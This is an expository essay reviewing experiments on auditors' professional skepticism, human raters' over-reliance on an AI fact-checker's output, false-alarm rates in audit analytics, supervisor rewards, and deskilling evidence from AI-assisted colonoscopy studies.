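Audit reviewers start from someone else's conclusion every day, because the working papers they review record what the junior decided. Some working papers are already filled in with last year's risk assessments before the junior begins. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy* reports an experiment with audit staff, which confirmed earlier findings that these prefilled papers make auditors worse at judging this year's risks.

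A preparer's feelings can also influence a reviewer. Accounting Today's *Audit Reviews Don’t Make Up for Personal Biases* describes an experiment with 119 managers and senior managers from two of the four largest accounting firms, who had more than nine years' experience on average. They reviewed a fictional senior's work on the inventory of an electronics manufacturer whose main competitor had developed a possibly better and cheaper product. The senior had concluded either that the inventory needed no reduction in value or that it needed one of $1.2 million. According to Bloomberg BNA, the managers' recommendations could differ widely depending on whether they read that the senior had found the client's controller extremely pleasant or "extremely unpleasant, arrogant and condescending". The controller's manners had no bearing on what the inventory was worth.

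Reviewers do resist when they can see that a preparer is trying to persuade them. In Tan and Yip-Ow (2001), *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions*, a preparer had concluded either that a major customer would pay its debt to the client or that it would not. Some reviewers got a neutral memo, while others got one that emphasized the evidence for the preparer's conclusion and downplayed the evidence against it. Reviewers relied less on the conclusion when the memo was slanted. Every reviewer saw a conclusion, so the experiment can't show what they would have decided from the evidence alone.

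A reviewer who becomes wary when writing is slanted may relax when its tone is even, and language models write summaries in an even tone whether or not they have left out something important. Expecting a slant doesn't reliably help. Tan and Trotman (2003), in *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers*, studied how well reviewers found two kinds of error, wrong conclusions and faulty documentation, when preparers emphasized one kind or the other. Reviewers' expectations about preparers helped them find some errors and hindered them in finding others, depending on how sensitive the reviewers were to such tactics.

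### Raters with more or less of an AI's output

The audit experiments varied how a memo presented its case, but a firm or an AI developer also has to decide whether to show the checker a conclusion at all. In experiments directly relevant to that decision, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed different people different parts of one AI's work on a set of sentences.

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had already labeled the sentences as accurate or inaccurate, with three voting on each. The checking model rated each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed, so 31 out of 50 meant 62 percent.

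In the first round, 475 people recruited online, with no special skill in fact-checking, rated the sentences without help. Individually they were right 75.1 percent of the time, and a majority vote among the people who rated the same sentence was right 80.6 percent of the time. The AI alone was right 87.7 percent.

The researchers then accepted the AI's rating whenever its confidence was above 62 percent and used the human vote for the remaining 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and the human vote 71.3 percent. Using the human vote there raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3 percent. This is complementarity, even though the people were less accurate than the AI overall. The researchers chose the cutoff and measured the result on the same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

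Even if people had judged all 280 of their sentences correctly, the combined accuracy would have been only 93.5 percent. The figures imply that the AI made about 235 errors, about 125 of them on the 1,638 sentences that no person rated.

Next, the researchers tried to help people rate the 280 more accurately. They drew raters from the same pool as before and divided them into ten groups, spreading those who had taken part in the first round evenly across the groups. One group had no help, and the other nine each saw something different from the AI. The AI's complete output consisted of the search results, quotations it had selected from them, its reasoning about each claim, its ratings, and its confidence. One of the nine groups saw two complete outputs supporting opposite ratings. The table shows how often individual raters in three of the ten groups were right. Individuals do worse than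 majority votes, so the first row is lower than the 71.3 percent above.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI's rating was right | When the AI's rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and ratings | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure follows from the others in its row. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and ratings did much worse than raters with no help, and Jain and colleagues used this difference to measure over-reliance. When the AI was right, the raters who saw its reasoning and ratings gained nearly as much, so the two effects almost canceled out. A manager who looked only at the first column would conclude that showing the AI's reasoning and ratings did little, even though it changed a great many of the raters' answers.

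Showing raters the AI's rating along with either its reasoning or its confidence caused significant over-reliance. Raters who saw only the rating also did worse on the sentences the AI got wrong, but the difference fell just short of significance. Showing search results without the selected quotations did not change accuracy. Only the group that saw search results and quotations, but no reasoning or rating, did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong.

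Raters read in the instructions that the AI was still learning and could make mistakes, and they saw another warning on the display that its output might mislead them. In another test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80 percent of their ratings right. The offer did not reduce their over-reliance on the AI's reasoning and ratings. In the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, people followed wrong answers less often when more money was at stake. Extra effort may help people less when they judge a false claim backed by a plausible argument than when they trace a path through a maze.

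Every kind of help made raters spend longer on each sentence than raters without help did, so they were not simply saving time. Those who saw quotations took much longer, perhaps because they followed more of the links.

### When the raters had more practice

To find out how much the quotations could add to the combined system, Jain and colleagues tested them again with enough raters for a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5 percent of the 280 sentences, and the combined accuracy rose from 89.3 percent in the first round to 91.3 percent. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, because people who had rated sentences in either earlier round could take part again.

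A later round suggests that practice mattered a lot. The researchers invited back the same pool of raters, who by then had more fact-checking experience, and again compared people with and without help. All the human ratings in the next table are majority votes.

| Who rated the 280 sentences | Combined accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| People without help, first round | 89.3% |
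| People with quotations, middle round | 91.3% |
| People without help, later round | 90.3% |
| People with quotations, later round | 90.5% |
| People with the AI's full output, later round | 88.9% |

The practiced raters gained nothing measurable from the quotations. The full output, including the AI's confidence, now reduced individual accuracy on the 280 sentences to 70.0 percent, compared with 74.1 percent without help. This is probably because these raters could find good evidence themselves, so the AI added little except its opinion, which was wrong on two in five of these sentences. The combined system still did better than the AI alone in every version.

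The AI used in these experiments, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for the task, is now old. A better model would presumably make fewer errors, and the sentences it was unsure about might also be harder for people. The finding that the best form of help depends on the checker's existing ability seems most likely to last. A firm that tests a tool on new staff could therefore make the wrong decision for its experienced staff.

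### Evidence that an AI has chosen

Quotations may be no more neutral than a summary. An AI that picks three passages from fifty decides what the rater reads, and a rater who sees no verdict may not realize that the AI has made a case. Tan and Yip-Ow's reviewers could notice a preparer's slanted wording, but a rater who sees only a quotation from a respectable website has no such clue.

The objection has some force here, because search results alone made no difference, and raters improved only when the AI had also chosen quotations from them. The quotations a rater saw came from an attempt in which the AI had reached its final rating. When that rating was wrong, the rater was reading evidence that had led the AI to the wrong answer, or at least had not prevented it.

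Yet those raters did no worse than people without help on the sentences the AI got wrong. They were right 64.0 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent, so on average the AI's choice of quotations did not mislead them. Software had confirmed that every quotation matched its source word for word, so the AI could not soften or exaggerate a source as it might in a summary. Raters could also expand the full list of search results and do their own research.

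Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the average could combine two different situations. They sorted sentences by whether the AI's final rating was right and did not assess the quotations separately. In some cases, the AI may have found the decisive passage but misread it, and a person who saw the passage could correct the mistake. In others, it may have found only misleading passages, and a person who trusted them would also have reached the wrong answer. Separating these cases would require judging which answer the quotations supported for each sentence, then checking how well raters did when the quotations supported the wrong one.

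The study also can't show what would happen if the AI chose quotations to persuade. The AI in the study made unintentional mistakes, so its selections erred in no particular direction. An auditor more often gets evidence from an interested party. A manager who wants a figure approved will pick the documents that support it, and all of them may be genuine.

Quotations also work better for some checks than others. One good passage can usually settle whether phosphorus feeds algae. The consultancy's invoices are harder to check this way, because an accurate quotation from any one of them shows an ordinary bill from a supplier with a contract. The auditor needs to see the twelve side by side, and an AI would show her all twelve together only if it had already detected the pattern.

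## Noticing a problem and not acting on it

Suppose the software does detect the pattern and shows the auditor all twelve of the consultancy's invoices together. She sees that every bill is just under the £10,000 limit and suspects something is wrong. This is a skeptical judgment, but it doesn't help investors unless she takes a skeptical action, such as asking the finance director what the consultancy did. Asking would take hours from an audit that is already over budget and might annoy the client, and the finance director may have a good answer.

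Auditors often face this choice when they are short of time. In *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I*, Schaefer and Brazel describe a survey in which auditors said they often worked more hours than they believed they could without audit quality starting to suffer. In another survey, partners whose clients had to file their accounts sooner said the time pressure may have made their teams less skeptical.

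### Charts that somebody else made

An audit data analytic is a software test or chart that auditors use to find unusual patterns in a client's data. Some auditors develop their own, and others inherit them from a colleague or a central team. *Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (Li, Brazel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether auditors who inherit a chart are less likely to follow up a red flag it reveals. The Journal of Accounting Research published it online in September 2025. An October 2023 draft, *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (Li, Brazel and colleagues, 2023), describes the experiment in detail.

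The participants were 173 senior auditors in the Netherlands, with 4.5 years' experience on average. Each had to decide whether the reported sales of a sporting-goods business looked reasonable. Sales had grown in line with the budget, the industry and the company's other accounts. But non-financial measures, such as the number of customers and employees, had fallen sharply. A business that reports more sales with fewer customers and staff may have invented some of the sales, and earlier research had found the same mismatch at companies that committed fraud.

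Most of the auditors could look at five charts, one of which compared sales growth with the change in the non-financial measures and so revealed the red flag. The researchers randomly assigned the auditors to groups that differed in where the charts came from:

- Developers wrote down what data they would use and where they would get it. They then read that they had spent 20 working hours on the charts, and drew one of the five in a spreadsheet. It was a chart that did not show the red flag.
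- Inheritors read only that a colleague called Sam had made the charts.
- Memo readers inherited the charts too, but also got a memo from Sam about how he had made them.
- A final group had the same figures but no charts.

Developers drew only one chart, and the researchers then gave them the same five finished charts that the inheritors received. Everyone read that the work was about to go over budget and that the client's filing deadline was near, so asking for more work had an obvious drawback. In the table, auditors "raised the red flag" if they said they would tell their audit manager about it, ask the client's management about it, or test the non-financial figures.

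| | Auditors | Asked for more testing | Raised the red flag | Mentioned it when asked afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 35 | 54% | 37% | 31% |
| Inheritors | 34 | 26% | 21% | 29% |
| Memo readers | 70 | 34% | 47% | 46% |
| No charts | 34 | No significant difference from inheritors | 53% | 41% |

Developers were twice as likely as inheritors to ask for more testing (54 percent versus 26 percent). NC State's press release on the published article, *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, gives the same figures. It adds that the 54 percent also went to their boss or the company's management, but this is a separate measure in the draft, where only 37 percent of developers raised the red flag, compared with 21 percent of inheritors. At least six developers must therefore have asked for more testing without naming the red flag as a reason. The difference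 in raising the red flag fell just short of significance, even on a test that looked only for the predicted effect.

In the draft, 53 percent of auditors who had only the figures raised the red flag, compared with 21 percent of those who inherited a chart showing it. Developers and auditors without charts were about equally skeptical overall, so charts were not harmful in themselves. Auditors without charts spent 42 percent more time on the data than developers did and opened the underlying figures 73 percent more often.

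Inheritors seem to have noticed the red flag about as often as developers did. After the case, the researchers asked the auditors whether they had seen anything inconsistent in the data, and 31 percent of developers and 29 percent of inheritors mentioned the red flag. The ten inheritors who mentioned it rated their confidence that it deserved investigation at 7.9 out of 10 on average. Yet only seven inheritors had raised it during the case, so at least three of the ten had not reported what they saw.

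These percentages probably understate how many auditors noticed the problem, since thirteen developers raised the red flag during the case but only eleven mentioned it afterward. Developers rated the risk of a misstatement at 5.17 out of 10, compared with 4.15 for inheritors, a difference that fell short of the usual level of statistical significance. Inheriting a chart may have made auditors somewhat less likely to notice the problem, and with only about 35 auditors in each group, the experiment could have missed that effect. It found a clear gap in asking for tests and no clear gap in noticing, which doesn't establish that both groups noticed equally.

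### Ownership and the memo

Li and colleagues explain the gap with psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own. People can come to feel this way about something by controlling it, knowing it well or putting work into it. An auditor who thinks of a chart as hers may feel responsible for following up on an odd line in it. If Sam made the chart, she may feel that the line is Sam's responsibility.

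Developers rated their feeling of ownership over the charts at 4.74 out of 10 on average, and inheritors rated theirs at 3.63. Auditors who felt more ownership were more likely to ask for more testing, and the researchers used a statistical analysis to attribute part of the two groups' difference in testing requests to this feeling. But they didn't vary the feeling directly, so something else about developing a chart could have increased both the ownership and the testing. Greater trust in the charts doesn't seem to explain the difference, because developers and inheritors were about equally confident that the charts were reliable.

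A firm can't have every auditor rebuild every chart, so the researchers tried a remedy that takes less work. Sam's memo listed the data he had used and the five charts he had made. It also recorded that he had spent 16 hours choosing, collecting and checking the data, and four more deciding how to display it. It did not mention the red flag.

According to the draft, 47 percent of memo readers raised the red flag, most of them by telling their manager, compared with 21 percent of inheritors without a memo. But 34 percent of memo readers asked for more testing, which was not significantly more than the 26 percent of inheritors without a memo and was well below the developers' 54 percent. In NC State's press release, Brazel calls the 34 percent "substantially better", but an eight-point difference between groups of this size could easily be chance.

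At least nine of the 70 memo readers told their manager about the red flag without asking for more testing themselves. This may be enough if the manager investigates, but it leaves the decision to spend more time to someone who is probably just as worried about the budget.

It is unclear why the memo worked. The published article's abstract attributes the effects to psychological ownership, but in the draft, memo readers did not feel significantly more ownership of the charts than other inheritors did. The researchers also asked some memo readers to imagine themselves in Sam's place. This made no difference, so they combined the two groups of memo readers.

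The researchers then divided the auditors by their empathy scores on a questionnaire. Among the more empathetic, 55 percent of memo readers raised the red flag, compared with 11 percent of other inheritors. Among the less empathetic, the figures were 38 and 33 percent. Empathetic auditors may have come to share Sam's sense of ownership, but the groups were small, and the researchers made this comparison after the simpler explanation had failed.

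A more mundane explanation is that memo readers knew where to look. The memo listed a chart comparing sales growth with non-financial measures, which the other inheritors hadn't read about before they opened the charts. Afterward, 46 percent of memo readers mentioned the red flag, compared with 29 percent of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. A future experiment could separate the explanations by giving some auditors only the list of charts and others only the account of Sam's hours.

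The experiment also tested ownership only where it would help, with a chart that correctly revealed a problem. The ownership that would lead an auditor to follow up a warning from a chart she had developed might also lead her to defend the chart if it wrongly made the sales look normal. Li and colleagues expect auditors to inherit nearly all their more advanced tools, including AI, from central teams. If so, firms will have to rely on something like the memo, which did not bring back the testing.

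### When most alarms are false

Even an auditor who feels responsible for a tool may stop following up its warnings if they are usually false alarms. Li explains in *Behavioral challenges to professional skepticism in auditors’ data analytics journey* that software flags far more anomalies when it tests every transaction instead of a sample, and that auditors don't have the budget to investigate them all. Many are false positives, which look wrong but have an ordinary explanation.

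Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real. Let b be the share of items that are misstated, h the share of misstated items that the tool flags, and f the false-positive rate, which is the share of sound items that it flags. Then

chance that an alarm is real = b · h / [b · h + (1 − b) · f]

Suppose that 2 percent of items are misstated and the tool flags 90 percent of those. If it also flags 5 percent of sound items, the chance that an alarm is real is

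0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.067 = 27%

If it flags 20 percent of sound items instead, the chance falls to 0.018 / 0.214, or 8 percent. For 1,000 items, the two tools compare as follows:

| | False-positive rate of 5% | False-positive rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 18 | 18 |
| False alarms | 49 | 196 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 27% | 8% |
| Hours of follow-up per misstatement found, at two hours an alarm | 7 | 24 |
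| Chance that ten alarms chosen at random are all false | 4% | 42% |

Both tools flag the same 18 misstatements, so an auditor who followed up every alarm would find the same number with either. But with the noisier tool, she could easily spend 20 hours investigating ten alarms and find no misstatements. Even with the better tool, almost three alarms in four are false, because misstatements are rare. An alarm would be more likely to be real than false only if the false-positive rate were below about 1.8 percent.

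*Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions* (Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with practicing auditors that varied how often a tool's red flags were false. When the false-positive rate was higher, the auditors were less skeptical of the red flags. When supervisors consistently rewarded skepticism, auditors became more skeptical, but only if the false-positive rate was lower.

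Some of this decline may be reasonable, because an alarm from a noisy tool is weaker evidence. Suppose following up an alarm costs £500 and prevents a loss of £5,000 if the alarm is real. Before that cost, a follow-up saves an average of about £1,340 with the better tool and £420 with the noisier one, so it is worth making only with the better tool. An auditor who ignores the noisier tool's routine alarms may therefore be correctly following the rule for checking. But she is wrong to ignore the alarm about the consultancy's twelve invoices, which look suspicious even without it.

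Barr-Pulliam and colleagues recommend calibrating tools to produce fewer false positives. But a tool that needs stronger evidence before it raises an alarm will usually miss more real problems. For example, a tool might flag 90 percent of misstated items and 20 percent of sound ones. If its maker raised the threshold until it flagged only 5 percent of sound items, it would flag about 68 percent of misstated ones, under the bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory. Out of 20 misstatements, it would flag about 14 instead of 18.

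Auditors could still find more misstatements with the stricter setting if they followed up a larger share of its alarms. If they followed up 80 percent of alarms at the stricter setting and 40 percent at the looser one, they would find about 11 misstatements with the first and 7 with the second. They would find more with the looser setting only if they followed up its alarms at least three-quarters as often as those from the stricter one. To choose the better setting, a firm would need to know how its auditors respond to false alarms, which it can't learn by testing the software alone.

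### How supervisors judge a check that finds nothing

Whether an auditor follows up an alarm may also depend on how her supervisor will evaluate her for it. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) asked supervisors to evaluate staff who had investigated an issue. The staff member's judgments and actions were the same in every version, but the investigation found a misstatement in only some of them. Supervisors gave lower evaluations when it found none, even though the investigation had been appropriate. The researchers call this the outcome effect.

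Consulting a supervisor before investigating improved auditors' evaluations but didn't remove the outcome effect. Schaefer and Brazel report that the effect persisted even when the supervisors had approved the investigation. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* found that supervisors also failed to reward fruitless but justified checks even when the auditor had recorded the reason for going over budget. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in a replication also titled *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, found the same pattern, and their attempt to reduce it failed.

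Auditors expect their supervisors to judge them this way, so the effect can discourage checks before anyone makes them. Suppose a supervisor adds R points to an auditor's evaluation if she finds a misstatement and takes away P points if she finds nothing. If q is the chance that an alarm is real, following it up improves her evaluation on average only when

q · R > (1 − q) · P

With the better tool in the table, the reward for finding a misstatement would have to be more than 2.7 times the penalty for finding nothing, and with the noisier tool, more than 10.9 times. A noisier tool therefore makes the outcome effect a stronger deterrent, even if supervisors are no harsher than before.

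Researchers disagree about whether supervisors penalize these checks. Marshall, Mullis and colleagues point out that when auditors who find a misstatement get better evaluations than those who don't, supervisors may be rewarding the first group without penalizing the second. In two experiments with practicing auditors, they separated the effects of the check, its result and the extra hours. Supervisors rewarded auditors who found a misstatement but did not penalize auditors for finding nothing or for going over budget.

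If P is zero, following up can only help an auditor's evaluation, and her supervisor gives her no reason to ignore an alarm. To find out whether P is zero, a researcher has to compare an auditor who checked and found nothing with one who never checked, as well as with one who found something. Marshall and colleagues designed their experiments to make this kind of distinction, so their results are a serious challenge to the claim of a penalty. Even so, auditors who believe they will be penalized for a fruitless check may avoid it, whether or not their supervisors would mark them down.

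### Rewards that backfired

If auditors fear that a check that finds nothing will count against them, a firm could reward such checks. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, by Joseph Brazel, Justin Leiby and Tammie Schaefer, tests this remedy. The Accounting Review published the final version in its 2022 volume, and NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* describes that version's three experiments.

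In the first experiment, 112 auditors with three to five years' experience read that they had recently made a justified check that took time and found no misstatement. Half read that they had received a positive evaluation for it, and half a middling one. All then examined a client's sales, which had grown while its non-financial measures had fallen. The researchers made this red flag minor, moderate or severe.

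Auditors who had received the reward were less likely to act on the red flag. According to an earlier draft of the paper, they recognized that the more severe red flags were inconsistent with the client's claims, but they did not ask for more investigation of those than of the milder ones. They were also less willing to tell their manager about a severe red flag. This is better evidence that people can notice a problem and not act on it than the experiment with inherited charts, because the auditors' judgments changed with the severity of the red flag but their actions did not.

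The researchers attribute the result to the auditors' surprise. Auditors knew that supervisors seldom reward a check that finds nothing, so they treated the reward as luck and did not expect it again. People tend to avoid risks when they feel they are already ahead, and another check would have jeopardized the good evaluation. Answers to a questionnaire after the experiment supported this explanation. The reward may instead have had little effect, and auditors with the middling evaluation may have worked harder to improve it.

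The second experiment, with 36 professional auditors and 52 graduate accounting students, makes this alternative less likely. The professionals again followed up red flags less often after a reward, but the students followed them up more often. The reward did not surprise the students, presumably because they had not yet worked for supervisors who withheld it. Brazel concludes that professionals learn at work to stop following up red flags once they have been rewarded.

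In the third experiment, 71 accounting students worked on a similar case, and half of them read that their supervisor consistently supported justified checks, whatever the checks found. That half was more likely to identify and investigate red flags. A reward therefore seems to work when auditors can count on getting it again. But students in the second experiment responded to rewards differently from professionals, so the third experiment isn't enough to establish that a supportive supervisor would change an experienced auditor's habits.

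In an experiment by Barr-Pulliam and colleagues, consistent rewards made practicing auditors more skeptical, but not when the tool raised too many false alarms. In the first of the three reward experiments, auditors who had often received such rewards in their careers were more motivated to be skeptical, though this did not cancel the harm from the unexpected reward. A firm that occasionally rewards skepticism may therefore do worse than one that offers no reward, while a firm that rewards every justified check also has to keep its tools from raising too many false alarms.

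An audit firm that wants to reward skepticism also has to persuade supervisors to give the rewards. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer asked 127 supervising auditors to evaluate a junior who had correctly spotted a red flag, investigated it and found an innocent explanation. NC State's *How to Build a Team of ‘Appropriately Skeptical’ Financial Statement Auditors* reports that supervisors gave better evaluations if they tended to suspend judgment, if they had been rewarded for skepticism themselves, or if they had worked where junior and senior staff consulted each other freely. The researchers examined 19 possible influences, so one might appear to matter by chance. A survey also can't show that a consultative workplace causes supervisors to reward skepticism.

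Firms usually teach skepticism with cases that contain a misstatement, so trainees learn that a good check finds something. The earlier draft suggests adding cases in which the auditor rightly investigates the twelve invoices and finds that the consultancy did the work, and the instructor still praises the check.

### A partner's wishes and an impressive tool

Supervisors can also influence auditors by revealing which conclusion they prefer. In the experiment with 84 auditors that Accounting Today describes, a tool's reputation for sophistication strengthened the effect of the partner's known preference, but only when the partner wanted less skepticism.

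The researchers think this happens because a sophisticated tool makes auditors more confident that the partner will evaluate them well for reaching the conclusion the client prefers. They also suggest a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality improves people's opinion of unrelated ones. When the partner wanted more skepticism, auditors were already so worried about missing a misstatement that the tool's reputation made no difference.

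Judgment is harder to separate from action in this experiment, because the partner's wishes affected how auditors weighed the evidence. The rewarded auditors, by contrast, saw that the severe red flags contradicted the client's claims and chose not to act. An auditor who wants to please her partner may therefore come to have fewer doubts about the client, rather than suppressing the doubts she has. The researchers advise firms to be careful about how they promote new tools and to train auditors to tell which of a tool's features are relevant to the judgment at hand. A firm may make its staff more lenient just by telling them it has bought the most advanced software on the market.

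## Effects over years on auditors' skills and on real audits

Most of the experiments described so far took an hour or two, so they measure a tool's immediate effect on an auditor's judgment. An auditor who uses the tool for five years might also lose the ability to do the work without it, or never learn to. Her firm's audits could still improve meanwhile, because the tool finds errors that people used to miss.

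### Losing attention and losing skill

Suppose an audit senior has let software clear supplier invoices for three years, and she overlooks the consultancy's twelve invoices. Her manager switches the software off and asks her to read the invoices herself. If she spots the pattern that afternoon, her attention had lapsed, and the instruction was enough to restore it. If she reads every invoice carefully and still sees nothing odd, she has lost a skill and may need months of practice to recover it. A new graduate might miss the pattern too, but only because she never learned what a suspicious run of invoices looks like.

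A firm can correct a lapse the same day it notices it, but if its staff have lost the skill to do the work themselves, nobody can tell when the tool has failed or take over from it.

To distinguish the two, a researcher has to test people without the tool, preferably more than once, because a single test soon after the tool is removed can mislead. In the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who had used the constant system still did worse than the others after the automation was switched off, although an hour or so of use can hardly have destroyed a skill.

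### Why practice might disappear

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, about industrial plants and similar systems. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who must also watch the machine. Operators take over only when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than people who run a plant by hand, but they get less practice because the machine does the routine work. Bainbridge concluded that automation makes training more necessary. She also pointed out that the operators of her day had learned by running plants manually, and that their successors would not have that experience.

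In 1998 the accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed a theory of technology dominance, which concerns professionals who use software that gives expert advice. As Seethamraju and Hecimovic summarize it in *AI Use in Auditing*, people rely on such software less when they have more expertise in the task, and more when the task is complex, when they are familiar with the software, and when its reasoning resembles their own. The theory predicts that reliance eventually leads to deskilling.

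Software makers try to achieve two of these conditions, since a good product is easy to get used to and works the way its users think. A firm could therefore increase reliance just by buying better-designed tools. The theory also suggests a vicious circle in which reliance reduces expertise and people with less expertise rely on the software more, although the summary does not state this explicitly.

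In 2023 Sutton and colleagues extended the theory to explain when the harm occurs. They consider whether the user is a novice or an expert, how complex and repetitive the work is, and how the software is designed. Their main concerns about design are restrictive software, which gives users few choices about how to do a task, and software whose workings users can't see. The extended theory covers both people who lose knowledge through disuse and newcomers who never gain it.

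### Tests of the theory in auditing

Carlin Dowling and Stewart Leech studied a restrictive audit support system at one of the four largest accounting firms. They reported in 2014 that junior auditors felt the system made them better auditors because they could complete their tasks so easily. Seethamraju and Hecimovic call this an illusion of competence, since the juniors had learned how to operate the system and not how to make an audit decision. This is plausible, but the juniors' confidence doesn't prove that they lacked skill. To show deskilling, researchers would have had to give them an audit task without the system and compare them with juniors trained another way.

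Other studies that Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite come closer. In one from 2011, novices who relied on a system identified fewer weaknesses in a company's controls than novices who had to explore the case on their own. Missing weaknesses is the kind of omission error that triage produces, and the effect may have lasted only as long as the novices used the system. In another, from 2020, employees who had done a task with a system could no longer do it themselves when the system was discontinued or failed. This is consistent with deskilling, although the employees were not auditors. Two tests of the original theory supported most of its propositions, but it is easier to collect evidence about when people rely on software than about how that reliance affects them over the years.

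Seethamraju and Hecimovic also interviewed 14 people, including seven audit partners, about AI in their firms. The partners were not very worried. They said firms gave AI narrow, repetitive tasks and seldom required its use, and that junior staff were learning new technical skills to replace the old ones. One partner nevertheless described a dilemma much like Bainbridge's. If AI does the manual work, auditors lose the experience they need to judge that work, but if it makes the difficult judgments instead, they lose practice at those.

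The interviews are better evidence of what firms intend than of what happens to their staff. The partners learned the work by hand and have a reason to speak well of their firms' investments. The researchers say the partners' view may be optimistic and that a loss of competence could appear later, as the tools improve.

*Navigating Professional Skepticism in the Age of AI*, a study of seven junior auditors in Sweden, found some concern that AI was gradually displacing independent thinking. Juniors felt confident about challenging an AI when their firm kept encouraging them to ask questions. Where the firm's guidance ended with their initial training, their confidence depended on their own disposition. Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust* reports that 88 percent of auditors saw at least some risk to professional judgment in a survey by Caseware, which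 sells audit software. Neither the Swedish study nor the survey tested auditors' judgment.

### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

The best-known measurement of unaided performance comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to inspect the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that in late 2021 introduced an AI that marked possible growths on the screen. From then on, a random schedule determined which days the AI was on.

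The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They left out the first 100 examinations at each center after the AI arrived, to allow time for the doctors to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years.

| | Before the AI arrived | Afterward, AI off | Afterward, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
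| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower than before.

The supposed deskilling is the difference between the first two columns, but the random schedule makes only the last two comparable with each other. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study. The centers then had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients in the second period may have differed in ways that the adjustment didn't capture. Budzyń and colleagues list this among their study's limitations, along with the lack of data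 on how long doctors spent looking.

The last column strengthens this doubt, because even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it arrived. If the second group of patients had fewer adenomas, both rates would fall. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that the AI made up for only part of what the doctors had lost. They suggest that some trials overstate the benefits of AI because the doctors in the comparison group already depend on it. The difference between the first and last columns was not statistically significant after adjustment, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

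Other results also make a real loss of skill less likely. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the published objections, one of which is that neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly. The number per examination dropped from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. The detection rate also fell much more among the five women endoscopists, from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, than among the 14 men, from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. By these figures, the five women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. They had started with unusually high rates, which tend to fall anyway.

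If the decline was real, it was probably a lapse in attention more than a loss of skill. Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like, and these doctors still worked without AI on many days. Although the paper's title uses the word "deskilling", the researchers suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when the AI was off.

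### When the AI is taken away

A later Norwegian trial supports this reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI, while they used one, and after the researchers removed it. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

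| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower, with a confidence interval from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. The drop in the Polish study was larger than anything in that range, although the two studies counted different things. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been temporary, because those doctors were still using the AI on other days.

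The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. These doctors were still learning, and the last phase came on average about a year and a half after the first, so ordinary practice could have raised their detection rate enough to hide some harm from the AI. Some of them also did very few examinations in the last phase.

Two other colonoscopy studies provide evidence against deskilling. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses a Japanese group's finding that detection without AI did not decline after an AI was introduced. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with AI did better in their later independent work than doctors trained without it, but they studied only six people. Sánchez, who reviewed AI in clinical reasoning generally, found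 direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

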